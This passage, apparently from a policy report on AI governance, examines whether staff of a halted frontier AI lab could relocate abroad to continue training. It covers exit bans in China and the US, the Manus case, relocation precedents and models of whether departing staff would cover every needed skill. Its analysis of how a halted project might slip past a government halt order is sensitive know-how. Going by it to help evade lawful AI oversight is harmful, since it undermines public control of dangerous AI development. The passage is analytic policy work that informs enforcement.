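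These precedents suggest that a determined host could admit a minimum team within days if it accepted the political consequences. Canada used its 2023 permit to compete with American employers for staff, but the permit did not help anyone continue work that the American government had banned. Britain, Canada and most EU countries depend on the United States for defence and trade, so they might refuse a team that had left to avoid an American halt order. They would have more reason to help if they thought the order illegitimate, or if it had not come from an ally.

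## Permission to leave the home country

An engineer with a visa from the host state still cannot move if the home state blocks their departure. China has reportedly kept two AI founders from leaving, and has required leading researchers at private companies to ask permission to travel. The United States can act within days to stop a named person from leaving, but no existing law clearly lets it keep hundreds of citizens in the country because of their occupation. It has more power over foreign staff, and used that power against scientists in the 1950s.

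### What counts as an exit restriction

An exit restriction is a home state's rule or order that stops a person from leaving or requires them to get approval first. A visa refusal comes from the country the person wants to enter, and they can still apply to another. A travel warning is only advice. In September 2026, for example, the US State Department told Americans to "exercise increased caution in mainland China" (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*).

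Some Chinese employers keep their staff's passports, which can make an employer's travel policy harder to tell apart from a state ban. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treat keeping passports as an internal matter for the employer. Border officers enforce a ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration service. An employee without a passport can't board the plane whether or not there is a state ban, but a state ban would still apply after they resigned.

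### How Manus left China and its founders got stuck there

Manus is an AI agent made by Butterfly Effect, a company founded in Beijing in 2022. Its founders reportedly moved to Singapore in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. By early July the company had transferred more than 40 core technical staff there and was laying off staff in China (Zhang 2025, *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore*). If its roughly 120 employees in China included those who moved, up to 80 lost their jobs. KrASIA put the layoffs at "dozens". The company wanted better access to Nvidia chips and American investors, and no Chinese authority appears to have blocked the move.

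Manus built its product on other companies' models, so its engineers were not a frontier training team. But 40 of its staff left China within a few months, and most estimates of the number of people needed to repeat a known training run are lower than that.

The trouble began when Meta agreed to buy the company, in a deal reportedly worth about $2 billion:

1. On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, according to the legal publisher Chambers.
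2. On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the sale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.
3. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, summoned chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to Beijing. Both were based in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Officials questioned them about investment rules and then told them that they could not leave China.
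4. On April 27 the NDRC prohibited the sale and ordered the parties to undo it.
5. In August Manus said that it would return to independence, and by September it was operating under its founders again, as TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported.

The account of the travel ban comes from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter. They said the two men could still travel within China, according to Kaur's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country as it reviews sale* (2026). Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it had no information about a ban.

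The ban came too late to keep Manus's know-how in China. The company's engineers were already in Singapore, and by the time of the April decision Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and its investors had been paid, as Gordon (2026) reported in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*. But holding the founders gave Beijing leverage over a company that had left. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the business back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

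The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business, so a Singapore headquarters does not put a sale beyond their review if the company's technology, founders and engineers have close ties to China. This argument explains the decision on the sale, but regulators could hold the two founders only because they had returned to China.

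MiroMind, an AI company backed by the Chinese games entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, also moved its remaining staff out of China. Once all of a company's staff have left, the home government can hold only those who return to see family or attend a meeting, so a team that leaves against the government's wishes may have to stay away for years.

### China's travel approvals and the September 2026 rules

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were requiring leading AI researchers, founders and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get government approval before going abroad. Prior adds, citing The Information, that DeepSeek had asked some employees to hand in their passports. The authorities feared that Western companies would poach China's best engineers, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail article.

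The State Council, China's cabinet, then issued new rules on entry and exit. Premier Li Qiang signed them on July 22, and they took effect on September 15, as The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026) reported. The official text, published in Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), has 19 articles. Article 4 sets out three grounds for keeping a Chinese citizen in the country:

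| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | The immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the detention ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that harms national security or interests | A State Council department or the person's provincial government | 6 months to 3 years after return |
| Breaking export control, technology trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No stated limit |

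The last ground matters most for AI staff. No judge has to approve the ban, and the article sets no waiting period. Under Article 6, the department that decides on a ban must promptly tell the immigration authorities to enforce it. It must also give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and possible remedies. The department can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people may first learn of a ban at the airport.

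Lawyers disagree about when the rules let the authorities stop someone from leaving. Song and Guan conclude that the authorities need a violation, and cannot stop someone only because of their job or employer. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, finds a clear legal basis for bans on broader national security grounds, even without a breach of a particular export law. The wording of Article 4 favours Song and Guan. But a higher law, in force since 2013, already lets State Council departments stop citizens who may endanger national security and interests from leaving, and does not require a violation. That power fits the travel approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek better than the new Article 4 does, since nobody has accused those researchers of breaking a rule.

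A violation may also be easy to find. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. An engineer might break the export rules just by continuing the same AI work abroad.

On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now also need approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, summarised the report in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The measures were not a complete ban on travel, and it was unclear whether they applied to the families of all restricted staff. Officials reportedly planned to add more people over time. An executive who gets permission to travel has a strong reason to come back if their family can't leave without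 approval.

China's internet regulator said the rules targeted illegal activity, not ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero, quoted by Prior, thinks that restricting skilled workers will do more lasting damage than China's tighter controls on money. Engineers may refuse foreign postings if they fear an indefinite ban on their return. Bloomberg expected some to decide early in their careers whether to go abroad before their work became sensitive, and Gordon thinks founders may set up overseas from the start. Exit restrictions can therefore keep current specialists in the country but encourage the next generation to leave.

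### What the United States can do to its own citizens

The United States has no general system of exit permits, but a federal statute, 8 U.S.C. 1185(b), bars citizens from leaving the country without a valid passport, even in peacetime, unless the president provides otherwise. Revoking someone's passport therefore makes it unlawful for them to leave. Under its regulations, the State Department may revoke a passport if the holder's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The holder receives written notice and can ask for a hearing afterwards.

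Three Supreme Court decisions limit this power or confirm it:

- In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department had refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent, who would not swear an affidavit about Communist membership. The Court held that the freedom to travel abroad is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress had not authorised refusals based on beliefs or associations.
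- In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of Communist organisations whatever the purpose of their journey.
- In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Court upheld the revocation of a passport belonging to Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had set out to expose the agency's staff abroad. The government had offered him a hearing at five days' notice, and the Court held that a prompt hearing after the revocation was enough.

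An engineer who planned to continue a banned training run abroad would be closer to Agee's position than to Kent's, because the government would be objecting to conduct. But officials would need evidence about that engineer's plans, and after *Aptheker*, a list of everyone who had worked for the halted company would probably not be enough.

The State Department can revoke a passport quickly. In June 2013 it revoked the passport of Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had leaked secret documents, about a week after prosecutors charged him. He still flew from Hong Kong to Moscow the next day. Revocation works better before the person has left, because airlines can then refuse to carry them. It has no effect on foreign staff, who travel on their own countries' passports.

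The president's other powers are poorly suited to keeping research staff in the country. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Redwood Research expects the government to use against a departing company's money, excludes ordinary travel transactions. The State Department can bar the use of American passports in a country only if the United States is at war with it, fighting is under way there, or travellers' health or safety is in imminent danger. Britain and Canada would not meet any of these conditions. Section 1185(b) mentions "limitations and exceptions" set by the president, which is most naturally read as letting him adjust the passport requirement. An administration might argue that it also lets him bar a whole occupation from leaving, but *Kent* suggests that courts would want clearer words from Congress.

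Courts can also keep named people in the country. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and it can last 14 days before any extension. Such an order against a company could also bind employees who knew about it, but an order to stop training would not require them to stay in the country. Judges can forbid departure with an old writ called *ne exeat*, which the government uses mainly against people who owe taxes. In criminal cases, they often require defendants to surrender their passports as a condition of release. If a halt order carried criminal penalties, as it would under the Sanders–Casar bill, prosecutors could seek such conditions for anyone they charged, but they would need a separate case against each person.

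### Foreign staff and the precedent of the 1950s

The government has broader authority over non-citizens. Under another part of the same statute, the president can set rules for when they may leave. The regulations allow an officer to stop a non-citizen whose departure would be "prejudicial to the interests of the United States". One listed ground is having scientific or technical knowledge that an enemy or potential enemy could use against American defence. The person can ask for a hearing but cannot leave in the meantime.

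The United States used this kind of power against Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950, after officials withdrew his security clearance, he tried to return to China. Immigration officers detained him for about two weeks, and the government then kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years. It also stopped dozens of other Chinese scientists and students from leaving. Qian left in 1955 and later led China's missile programme.

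Qian's case shows that democracies can hold specialists back. The government hoped that his knowledge would be out of date by the time he left. AI methods change faster than rocket design did in the 1950s, so holding a researcher for even a year might remove much of the value of what they remembered about particular models. Their general research judgement would stay valuable for longer, as Qian's evidently did.

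The 1950s rule would be hard to use against staff moving to a friendly country. Officials would have to explain how a French engineer's return to Paris helped an enemy, and the French government would probably object. Officials would find it easier to restrict what foreign staff could see. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic did this for every foreign employee in one day, though it didn't stop anyone from leaving.

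### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea are democracies whose chip engineers Chinese companies have tried to recruit, and neither has a general ban on their leaving.

Since a change in the law in 2022, Taiwan has required people working on designated "core key technologies" to get approval before visiting mainland China if government funding for the work exceeds a set level. The requirement normally continues for three years after they leave the job, and they can be fined between NT$2 million and NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000) for violating it. The first list of technologies, from December 2023, included chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below. Engineers covered by the rule can still travel to other countries, such as the United States or Japan, without approval. Engineers whose work has no government funding don't need this approval even for China.

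South Korea relies more on contracts and monitoring. A 2022 law on strategic industries lets companies make agreements with designated specialists that bar them from moving to a foreign competitor for a time. A company that fears a leak can ask the government for records of those specialists' trips abroad. The justice minister can ban people from leaving while they are under criminal investigation or on trial, or if their departure would harm national interests. In urgent cases, investigators can have border officers stop a suspect before the minister approves, but must get that approval within hours. The person then has ten days to object.

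Taiwan's approach would do little to help a state enforce a halt order, because it is designed for a single dangerous destination, and a halted AI team could go to any country with enough chips. Travel records like South Korea's would help a government notice that several specialists had left at once, though perhaps not in time to stop them.

### How many people each power could reach

| Power | Does it need a finding about each person? | Could it reach hundreds of people in days? |
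|---|---|---|
| Chinese travel approval | Apparently not, since an important job seems to be enough | Yes |
| Chinese ban under the 2026 rules | Yes, a violation | Yes, because no court has to approve it |
| US passport revocation | Yes, about the person's activities abroad | Possibly, but identical letters would be hard to defend in court |
| US order against a foreigner's departure | Yes, though knowledge can be the ground | Perhaps, if the destination is hostile |
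| US court order against departure | Yes | Unlikely |
| Taiwanese travel approval | No, the job and its funding are enough | Yes, but only for mainland China |
| South Korean exit ban | Yes | Probably only for people under investigation |

The number of staff a government has to stop from leaving depends on how easily they can replace one another. Suppose 300 people could do the work and any 15 of them would be enough. The government would have to stop 286 to keep the team below 15. If the work also needed one of only four people who could write a certain kind of chip-level code, stopping those four would be enough. The government could seek four passport revocations in a few days, with evidence for each. It would first have to know whom to stop, but the published credits for GPT-4 name the people responsible for particular tasks.

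Restrictions on departure also do not stop people from communicating or working across borders online. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had breached a rocket engineer's right to leave by refusing him a passport for years because he knew state secrets. The Court reasoned partly that he could have passed on what he knew without travelling. Similarly, an AI engineer barred from leaving could operate a cluster abroad over the internet.

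### What an emergency could change

Democracies have stopped far larger groups from leaving when they considered the danger serious enough. In March 2020, because of the coronavirus pandemic, Australia used a 2015 biosecurity law to bar its citizens and permanent residents from going abroad without an exemption. The Federal Court upheld the ban in 2021, and it lasted until November of that year, when vaccinated people could leave freely again. Ukraine stopped most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving as soon as Russia invaded in February 2022.

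These governments restricted huge groups without making findings about individuals, but they were responding to dangers the public could see. A ban on a few thousand AI staff would affect far fewer people, so it might meet less political resistance. But it would single out an occupation, and the staff's employers could afford good lawyers.

The US Congress could pass a narrower law than the one the Supreme Court struck down in *Aptheker*, requiring people who had recently worked on frontier training to get approval before taking up similar work abroad, with quick decisions and an appeal to a judge. The State Department already denies passports in bulk to parents whom a state has certified as owing more than $2,500 in child support, and a federal appeals court has upheld that rule. This is only a partial precedent, because each of those parents has an unpaid debt, whereas most AI staff would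 have done nothing wrong.

Australia's law was already in force when the pandemic began. If Congress started writing a law to restrict exit only after a halt order, a minimum team of 5 to 15 people could leave on ordinary flights before the law passed. Redwood Research's view that American staff could probably move abroad is therefore reasonable for citizens under current law, except those already charged with a crime.

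## Whether staff would agree to go

When employers have moved and asked their staff to follow, between about 10% and about 70% have gone. None of those employees risked prosecution by going, and nobody seems to have asked the staff of a frontier laboratory whether they would emigrate to continue banned work. Most would probably refuse, but a small project could still go ahead if those who accepted had all the essential skills between them.

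### From saying yes to staying

People can say in a survey that they would consider moving without giving anything up. Accepting an offer means leaving a job and often persuading a partner. They then have to get a permit and move their household, and they may still go home a few months after arriving.

Losses compound at each stage. Suppose that 60 of 100 engineers say they would move, half of those accept a real offer, 90% of those who accept arrive in time, and 80% of those who arrive stay for a year. About 22 of the 100 would still be working abroad after a year, just over a third of those who said they would go. Some people who leave a large laboratory later return, as Yi Tay did.

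### Personal reasons, fear and agreement with the order

One engineer may refuse because her husband has a good job and her children like their school. Another would happily live in London but fears arrest when he returns to visit his parents. A third may think the government was right to stop the training.

An employer can often deal with personal obstacles, for example by finding a job for an employee's partner or paying school fees. It can do much less about fear of prosecution, which depends on the home state's law and how far it reaches. The prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill would frighten many people who might otherwise be persuaded by a large bonus. Staff who agree with the order are the hardest to win over, because they think the work should stop.

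People may also leave because of their convictions. Metz and Tan reported that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, moved from Anthropic to Google partly because he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's public statements about China. He believed most of his colleagues also disagreed with the statements, but he saw no way to stay. Joining another American company is a much smaller step than emigrating. Still, an engineer who thought a halt order foolish or illegitimate might make sacrifices that others would not.

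The reasons people give may not be their real ones. Someone who fears prosecution has good reason to talk about schools instead, because prosecutors could later use a message about legal risk as evidence that the person knew the work was illegal.

### What surveys have asked

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant survey of AI researchers, conducted in September and October 2019. The team contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) responded, including 209 who lived in the United States. Respondents selected any foreign countries to which they thought they had more than a 25% chance of moving, for work or study, within three years.

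Among those living in the United States, 37% selected no country, so 63% selected at least one. Far fewer than 63% expected to leave, because someone who put their chance at 30% probably expected to stay. Taken at face value, the answers imply that at least 16% would leave within three years, since each of the 63% gave at least a 25% chance of moving (0.63 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16).

The most popular destination after the United States was Britain, which 35% of people living elsewhere selected, followed by Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%) and France (16%). Britain and Canada also have some of the fastest routes to a work permit. Past ties made a large difference for some countries. For example, 53% of respondents with a first degree from China selected China.

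When Zwetsloot and colleagues asked what would matter in a decision to move, 91% of respondents chose professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate, and 60% having friends or family in the destination country. The high figure for professional opportunities suggests that a halt order would make more people willing to leave, because it would remove the work that keeps many of them in the United States. But opportunities abroad are not always enough. The same paper cites a 2012 survey of 2,314 *Nature* readers, in which more than 60% expected China to lead in biological and physical science by 2020 but only 8% said they would move there.

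In a more recent Nature poll, in March 2025, 75.3% of respondents said they were "considering leaving the country" because of the disruption after the Trump administration cut research funding. About 1,650 people answered through the journal's website, newsletter and social media. *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'* (Rascius, 2025) reports that Nicky Phillips, an editor at Nature, said they were not a representative sample of American researchers. People who were worried or angry had more reason to respond. Eos' *Majority of Polled Scientists Considering Leaving United States Signaling Brain Drain* puts the number of scientists among them at 1,200 or more, so some respondents may not have been scientists.

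Young researchers were only slightly keener to go. Scoles (2026), in *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad—and they aren't looking back*, reports that 78% of the postdocs and doctoral students in the poll (803 of 1,030) were considering a move. "Considering" could mean anything from applying for jobs to talking about leaving with a colleague.

### What researchers have done

Some of those considering a move did look for work abroad. US scientists sent nearly a third more applications for foreign jobs in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Hamilton's *After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K.* (2026). Nobody can count how many have left nationwide, according to the Associated Press's *'I don't think here is our home anymore'* (2026), but the 2025 graduates of US physics doctoral programmes left the country at the highest rate in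 30 years.

In individual cases, even researchers who wanted to move have done so slowly. The physicist Kenneth Long moved to France in February 2026 through a recruitment scheme that the French research agency CNRS had launched in April 2025. Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist in California, was due to start work in London in summer 2026, about a year and a half after the change of government that made her doubt whether to take another American job. She accepted a pay cut, and her partner, an aerospace engineer, could find work there too. Two neuroscientists who were moving to Birmingham planned to keep emeritus positions at their old university, which would make it easier to return.

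An AI company could hire faster than a university, without waiting for an academic year to end. But these scientists could discuss their plans openly, and no law stopped them from continuing their research in either country.

For AI researchers, the most widely reported figure is a ratio of 30 to one between the United States and China, from the Carnegie Endowment's study of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For every 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree who worked in the United States, one with an American first degree worked in China. The study compared where people were working, and many of the 30 had probably arrived years earlier, but some press reports presented the ratio as a count of moves. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described one researcher making "the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers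 working in the United States, and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) wrote of a "reverse move".

The ratio is also high partly because more than four times as many people in the sample had a first degree from China as from the United States. Allowing for that, a researcher from China was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as one from the United States was to work in China (30 × 13 ÷ 57 ≈ 7). The ratio has fallen since 2022, when it was 46 to one. It also leaves out Chinese researchers who returned from America, because someone who studied in Beijing, worked in California and went home counts only as a Chinese researcher in China.

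*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 leading researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere, despite visa delays, travel bans and prosecutions of Chinese scientists in those years. Across all fields, Chinese researchers are leaving the United States in their thousands, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). By 2025, 41 of the 87 AI researchers worked for American companies, and many of them had come from universities. Good jobs at these companies may have made the AI researchers more willing to stay, but a halt order would end some of the best of those jobs.

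A few departures can still matter a lot. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

People who grew up in the United States seem even less mobile. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 89% of the researchers with American first degrees were working in the country in 2025, compared with 69% for China and 60% for Europe. The foreign staff of an American laboratory are therefore probably more likely than their American colleagues to accept an offer abroad, especially from their own country.

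### When the employer moves

The closest parallels to an offer under a halt order are cases in which an organisation moved and its staff had to choose between the new place and a new job. They differ from a halt order in important ways:

| Move | Staff affected | Who went | Main differences from a halt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statistics office, London to Newport and Titchfield | About 1,000 | 101 | Same country, and similar work was legal everywhere |
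| Two US agriculture agencies, Washington to Kansas City | Holders of 547 posts | Probably fewer than half | Same country, with other jobs close to home |
| European Medicines Agency, London to Amsterdam | About 900 | About 70% | 16 months' notice, and EU citizens needed no permit |
| Deutsche Bank's technology centres, Russia to Germany | About 1,500 | Hundreds | War and sanctions gave staff strong reasons to leave |
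| Microsoft's cloud and AI staff, China to several countries | 700 to 800 | Not published | The transfer was optional |

The British case had the lowest acceptance rate and some of the longest-lasting damage. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved its statistical work out of London in 2007. In 2015 Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the results for the government. Foster (2015) reports in *ONS move out of London "undermined UK statistics"* that about 90% of the London staff had left the organisation, and that only seven of the 101 who moved were senior civil servants. Bean found that people largely learn to compile national accounts on the job, so new staff could not quickly replace those who had left. He judged the harm to be significant, "though not necessarily permanent" (BBC, *Leaving London was bad for UK statistics, review says*).

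The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) gave its staff much less time to decide, about four months. In June 2019 it announced that most posts at its economic research service and its agency for research grants would move to Kansas City. *Agency Relocations* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the two agencies lost more than half of their staff. According to WNYC's *USDA Research Agencies 'Decimated' By Forced Move*, many refused to go because of family ties or a spouse's job, and found another employer. Agri-Pulse reported that the department's cost estimate for the move had not allowed for losses on that scale.

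The Economic Research Service published half as many journal articles and research reports in fiscal year 2020 as in 2018, according to Government Executive (2023). It kept up its outlook reports, which the law requires, by giving them priority over other work. An understaffed AI team could similarly keep one training run going by dropping everything else.

At the grants agency, seven of the eight budget staff left in a single year, which held up work that the rest of the agency was ready to do. By the end of March 2020, none of that year's grants to support agricultural universities had received a payment, whereas between a third and all of them had by the same point in earlier years. The agency hired replacements, borrowed five people from elsewhere in the department, and paid nearly all of the grants about two months late.

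GAO found that staffing and output at both agencies had largely recovered by September 2021, two years after the move. By then 66% of staff at the research service and 79% at the grants agency had been there two years or less. Economists and grant managers are much easier to find than people who have trained a frontier model, so an AI project would probably take longer to recover from similar losses, unless it could hire from other halted laboratories.

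The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, kept far more of its staff. It had to leave London because of Brexit, and in a 2017 survey about 80% of staff said they would probably move to Amsterdam, one of the most popular of the 19 candidate cities. By August 2018 the agency expected to lose about 30% of its staff. Some of these losses were due to Dutch employment rules, which prevented the agency from keeping certain temporary workers, rather than to refusals to move. The agency postponed work on guidelines and the publication of clinical data so that the remaining staff could concentrate on assessing medicines. The staff had a short distance to move, a secure employer and well over a year to find homes and schools. Most were also Europeans who had already moved abroad for work.

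The departures from Russia in 2022 are the best parallel for a fast relocation, because technology companies moved whole teams abroad within months. Deutsche Bank offered its Russian programmers jobs in Germany, and hundreds went to Berlin. Early in 2023 it offered severance to the roughly 500 still in Russia. JetBrains, a Czech company that makes programming tools, suspended its development work in Russia in March 2022 and moved hundreds of employees to other countries. Many staff of the search company Yandex also left. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business and kept a group of foreign ventures with about 1,300 employees. The parent, now called Nebius, rents out computing power for AI.

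These moves show that hundreds of engineers will emigrate quickly when their employer organises it and life at home has become worse. But these engineers had more reason to leave than a halted AI team would. Staying in Russia could mean working under sanctions and, from September 2022, being conscripted. Leaving was also less legally risky, because no Russian law banned their work or made it a crime to continue it in Berlin. Many who left also kept their jobs. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister estimated that 100,000 IT specialists were abroad and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies.

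In May 2024, in calmer conditions, Microsoft invited 700 to 800 cloud computing and AI staff in China to transfer to countries such as the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. It reportedly gave them only a few weeks to decide. The offer shows that a large company will ask hundreds of specialists to move at once, but Microsoft does not appear to have published how many accepted, so it is not evidence of how willing they were to go.

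### Pay, shares and family

Much of a frontier researcher's pay comes in shares, which the employer typically hands over in instalments over the following years. Researchers who resign normally lose the shares they don't yet own, called unvested shares, and a rival who wants to hire them has to make up for the loss.

A halt order could weaken this financial reason to stay. Suppose an engineer expects $4 million in shares over the next two years, and the order cuts the company's value by three-quarters. She would then give up only $1 million by resigning, so a new employer abroad could pay her a quarter as much to make up the loss. If investors expected the order to be short, or the company could still earn money from its existing models, the shares would fall by less and she would have more reason to wait.

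A researcher who transferred to the developer's own foreign branch could keep her shares, but only while the company survived. A new company could offer her its own shares. Redwood Research expects banks and customers to avoid a business that moved abroad to escape an American order, and if that is right, she might value the new shares at very little.

Wealth from shares they already own could make staff either more or less willing to go. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to emigrate without a salary for a while, or to stay at home and wait for the order to end. Large bonuses probably have less effect on such people than on junior engineers with student debt, who also tend to have less experience of record-sized training runs.

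Families keep many people where they are, as the USDA found, but they also draw some abroad. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a survey of AI doctoral graduates of American universities who had chosen to leave the United States. Family and friends abroad were highly relevant to the decision for 57% of them, and job opportunities for 58%. A French engineer with parents in Lyon might be glad to go home, but her American husband might refuse. If he works at the same laboratory, the project could lose them both.

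### Letters and collective decisions

People decide differently when they know what their colleagues will do. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within three days, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft unless the board resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, so they never had to carry out the threat.

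More than 90% of a frontier laboratory's staff were thus ready, at least on paper, to leave together at a few days' notice. Conditions were unusually favourable, since Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, most of them could have stayed in San Francisco, and no law prevented them from leaving. Staying also looked expensive, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. Some staff later said they had felt pressure to sign. Under a halt order, the same pressure could lead staff to leave or stay, depending on what respected colleagues decided.

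Signing a letter is much easier than acting on it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google then let the contract lapse, so others may have seen no need to leave.

Staff letters in 2026 have also concerned military use of AI. In February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their companies not to allow their models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. The signatories were willing to oppose their government publicly, many of them under their own names. They might not oppose a halt order, though, since people who worry about military AI may also want AI development to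 slow down. The laboratory employees who publicly backed the Sanders–Casar bill wanted the state to limit their own work.

### Whether the willing cover every skill

Suppose that a project needs ten essential skills, that four people have each of them, and that nobody has more than one. Each of the 40 people accepts an offer with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. On average 20 accept, which would be more than enough to repeat a known training run. But all four holders of a given skill refuse with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the project has ten chances to be unlucky. The probability that at least one person accepts for every skill is

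(1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 52%

If each person's probability of accepting is only 30%, the chance that at least one holder of every skill accepts falls to about 6%. With eight holders of each skill and acceptance back at 50%, it rises to about 96%. At the London statisticians' 10% acceptance rate, a project would need 26 holders of each skill to have an even chance.

Losses after acceptance reduce these figures further. If each person who accepts has a 90% chance of getting a permit in time, the 52% falls to about 38%. If one in five of those who arrive then leaves before the work is finished and can't be replaced, it falls to about 16%.

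Real people do not decide independently. They read the same legal advice, watch the same news and talk to one another. The table keeps the average acceptance at 50% but changes how the decisions hang together:

| How people decide | Four holders of each skill | Eight holders of each skill |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 96% |
| All face the same odds of accepting, equally likely to be 80% or 20% | 49% | 58% |
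| The holders of each skill all go or all stay | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The whole staff go or stay together | 50% | 50% |

The second row could describe fear of prosecution. If lawyers say the risk is small, most people accept and the project almost certainly covers every skill. If prosecutors charge somebody in the first week, most people refuse and the project almost certainly lacks at least one skill. Doubling the number of people who have each skill helps far less than it would if they decided independently, because the extra people fear the same thing.

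When average acceptance is low, a shared cause behind people's decisions can make the project more likely to cover every skill. Suppose everyone's chance of accepting is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, for an average of 30%. The project then covers every skill about 26% of the time, because it has a fair chance of doing so when everyone's chance of accepting is 50%. If people decided independently, each with a 30% chance of accepting, the figure would be 6%.

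Refusals do the most damage when whole groups refuse. Specialists in the same skill often work in the same team under one manager, so if a respected team leader stays, they may all stay. People who agree with the order may also be concentrated in a few groups. They are probably more common among staff who test models for danger than among those who write chip-level code, though nobody has published figures. A project might continue without its evaluation staff, knowing less about what its model could do, but it might not be able to start a training run without chip-level engineers.

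Personal reasons are the least likely to produce such clusters, because one engineer's children rarely affect another's decision. If most refusals were personal, an employer could therefore solve much of the problem by making more offers. If the halt order bound every American developer, the employer could also approach specialists from other laboratories, who would be short of frontier work too and would not follow the same team leaders. It would also help to hire people with two of the ten skills, or to use AI agents that could do part of a missing specialist's job.

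The home state could also offer incentives, such as well-paid public research posts, to the few people with a scarce skill. Russia tried incentives on a much larger scale in March 2022, offering IT workers cheaper mortgages and letting some of the younger ones defer military service. Many thousands left anyway, but a government trying to keep eight chip-level engineers could afford to offer each of them much more.

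## Home law and staff who work remotely or from abroad

Moving abroad makes staff harder to arrest, but Congress can still forbid American citizens to do certain work anywhere in the world. At present, no American statute clearly stops a citizen in London from helping to train a commercial AI model there, so the effect of a halt order on such staff would depend largely on its wording.

Four hypothetical engineers illustrate who would be legally exposed, and to what. After a halt order in the United States, all four work for a new British company that is training a frontier model on a cluster in Britain. Ruth works remotely from San Francisco. Tom, a US citizen, and Anil, an Indian citizen with a US green card, have moved to London. Luc, a French citizen who once worked for a Californian laboratory on a temporary visa, also lives in London now.

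### The power to forbid and the power to arrest

States usually claim authority over conduct on one of three grounds: it happened in their territory, their own citizens did it, or it had substantial effects at home even though foreigners did it abroad. In 1945, for example, an American appeals court applied competition law to a deal between foreign aluminium producers because they had intended to limit imports into the United States and had succeeded. This reasoning would apply more clearly to a foreign AI model that had broken into American computers than to one that had not yet harmed anybody.

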